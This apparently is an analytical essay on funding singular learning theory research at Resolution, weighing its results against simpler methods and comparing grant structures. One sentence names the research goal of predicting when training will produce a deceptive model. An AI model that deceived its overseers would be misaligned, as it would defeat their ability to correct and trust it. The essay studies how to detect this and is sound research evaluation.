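Singular learning theory, now one of Resolution's main lines of work, is a good test because it has been applied to real models. Developers are the obvious users of work on at least one problem it addresses, since a method that reduces reward models' bias towards long, formatted answers could change how they prepare training data. The larger goal is to predict when training will produce a deceptive model, but no one has publicly committed to act on such a prediction.

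The comparison with simpler methods is less encouraging. A basic measure of curvature did better than the learning coefficient in the study of Pythia-1B. SteerRM, which takes much less compute, achieved a gain similar to that from reweighting the training data, though on a different reward model.

The reweighting also carried over poorly to a Llama model. If the same happened with several more model families, researchers would have to recalculate it for each one, which would take considerable resources.

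Outsiders have begun to learn the tools. The MATS page *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* offers trainee researchers projects that use learning coefficients and related methods. But Murfet and Hoogland supervise the projects and helped develop this approach, so the programme is evidence of interest in the method but not yet of independent use.

A funder following these questions would keep supporting the research for now and ask for two results within about a year. The first is the missing comparison with influence functions and SteerRM on the same reward models. The second is the forecasting test suggested earlier, comparing the theory's predictions with those from curvature and loss. If the theory added nothing in either test, there would be little reason to keep funding it as an alignment tool. Success in both would justify paying for maintained software and for a trial that an AI company runs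 itself.

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution guarantees $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Those conditions measure how fast the organisation grows rather than whether its theories work. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project instead gives each of four projects $165,000 for one year with a possible extension (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*), so the funder can decide after a year whether to continue.

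The larger and looser commitment has some advantages. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, and speed is valuable if only a few years remain. Researchers who must show results every year may choose easy problems. Resolution is also meant to pursue several approaches at once, and its founders say that all of them could fail. A poor result for singular learning theory would be a reason to move money to Resolution's work on debate or game theory, not to close the organisation. Someone still has to decide when to move the money, though, which is easier if the researchers have agreed beforehand what a poor result would look like.
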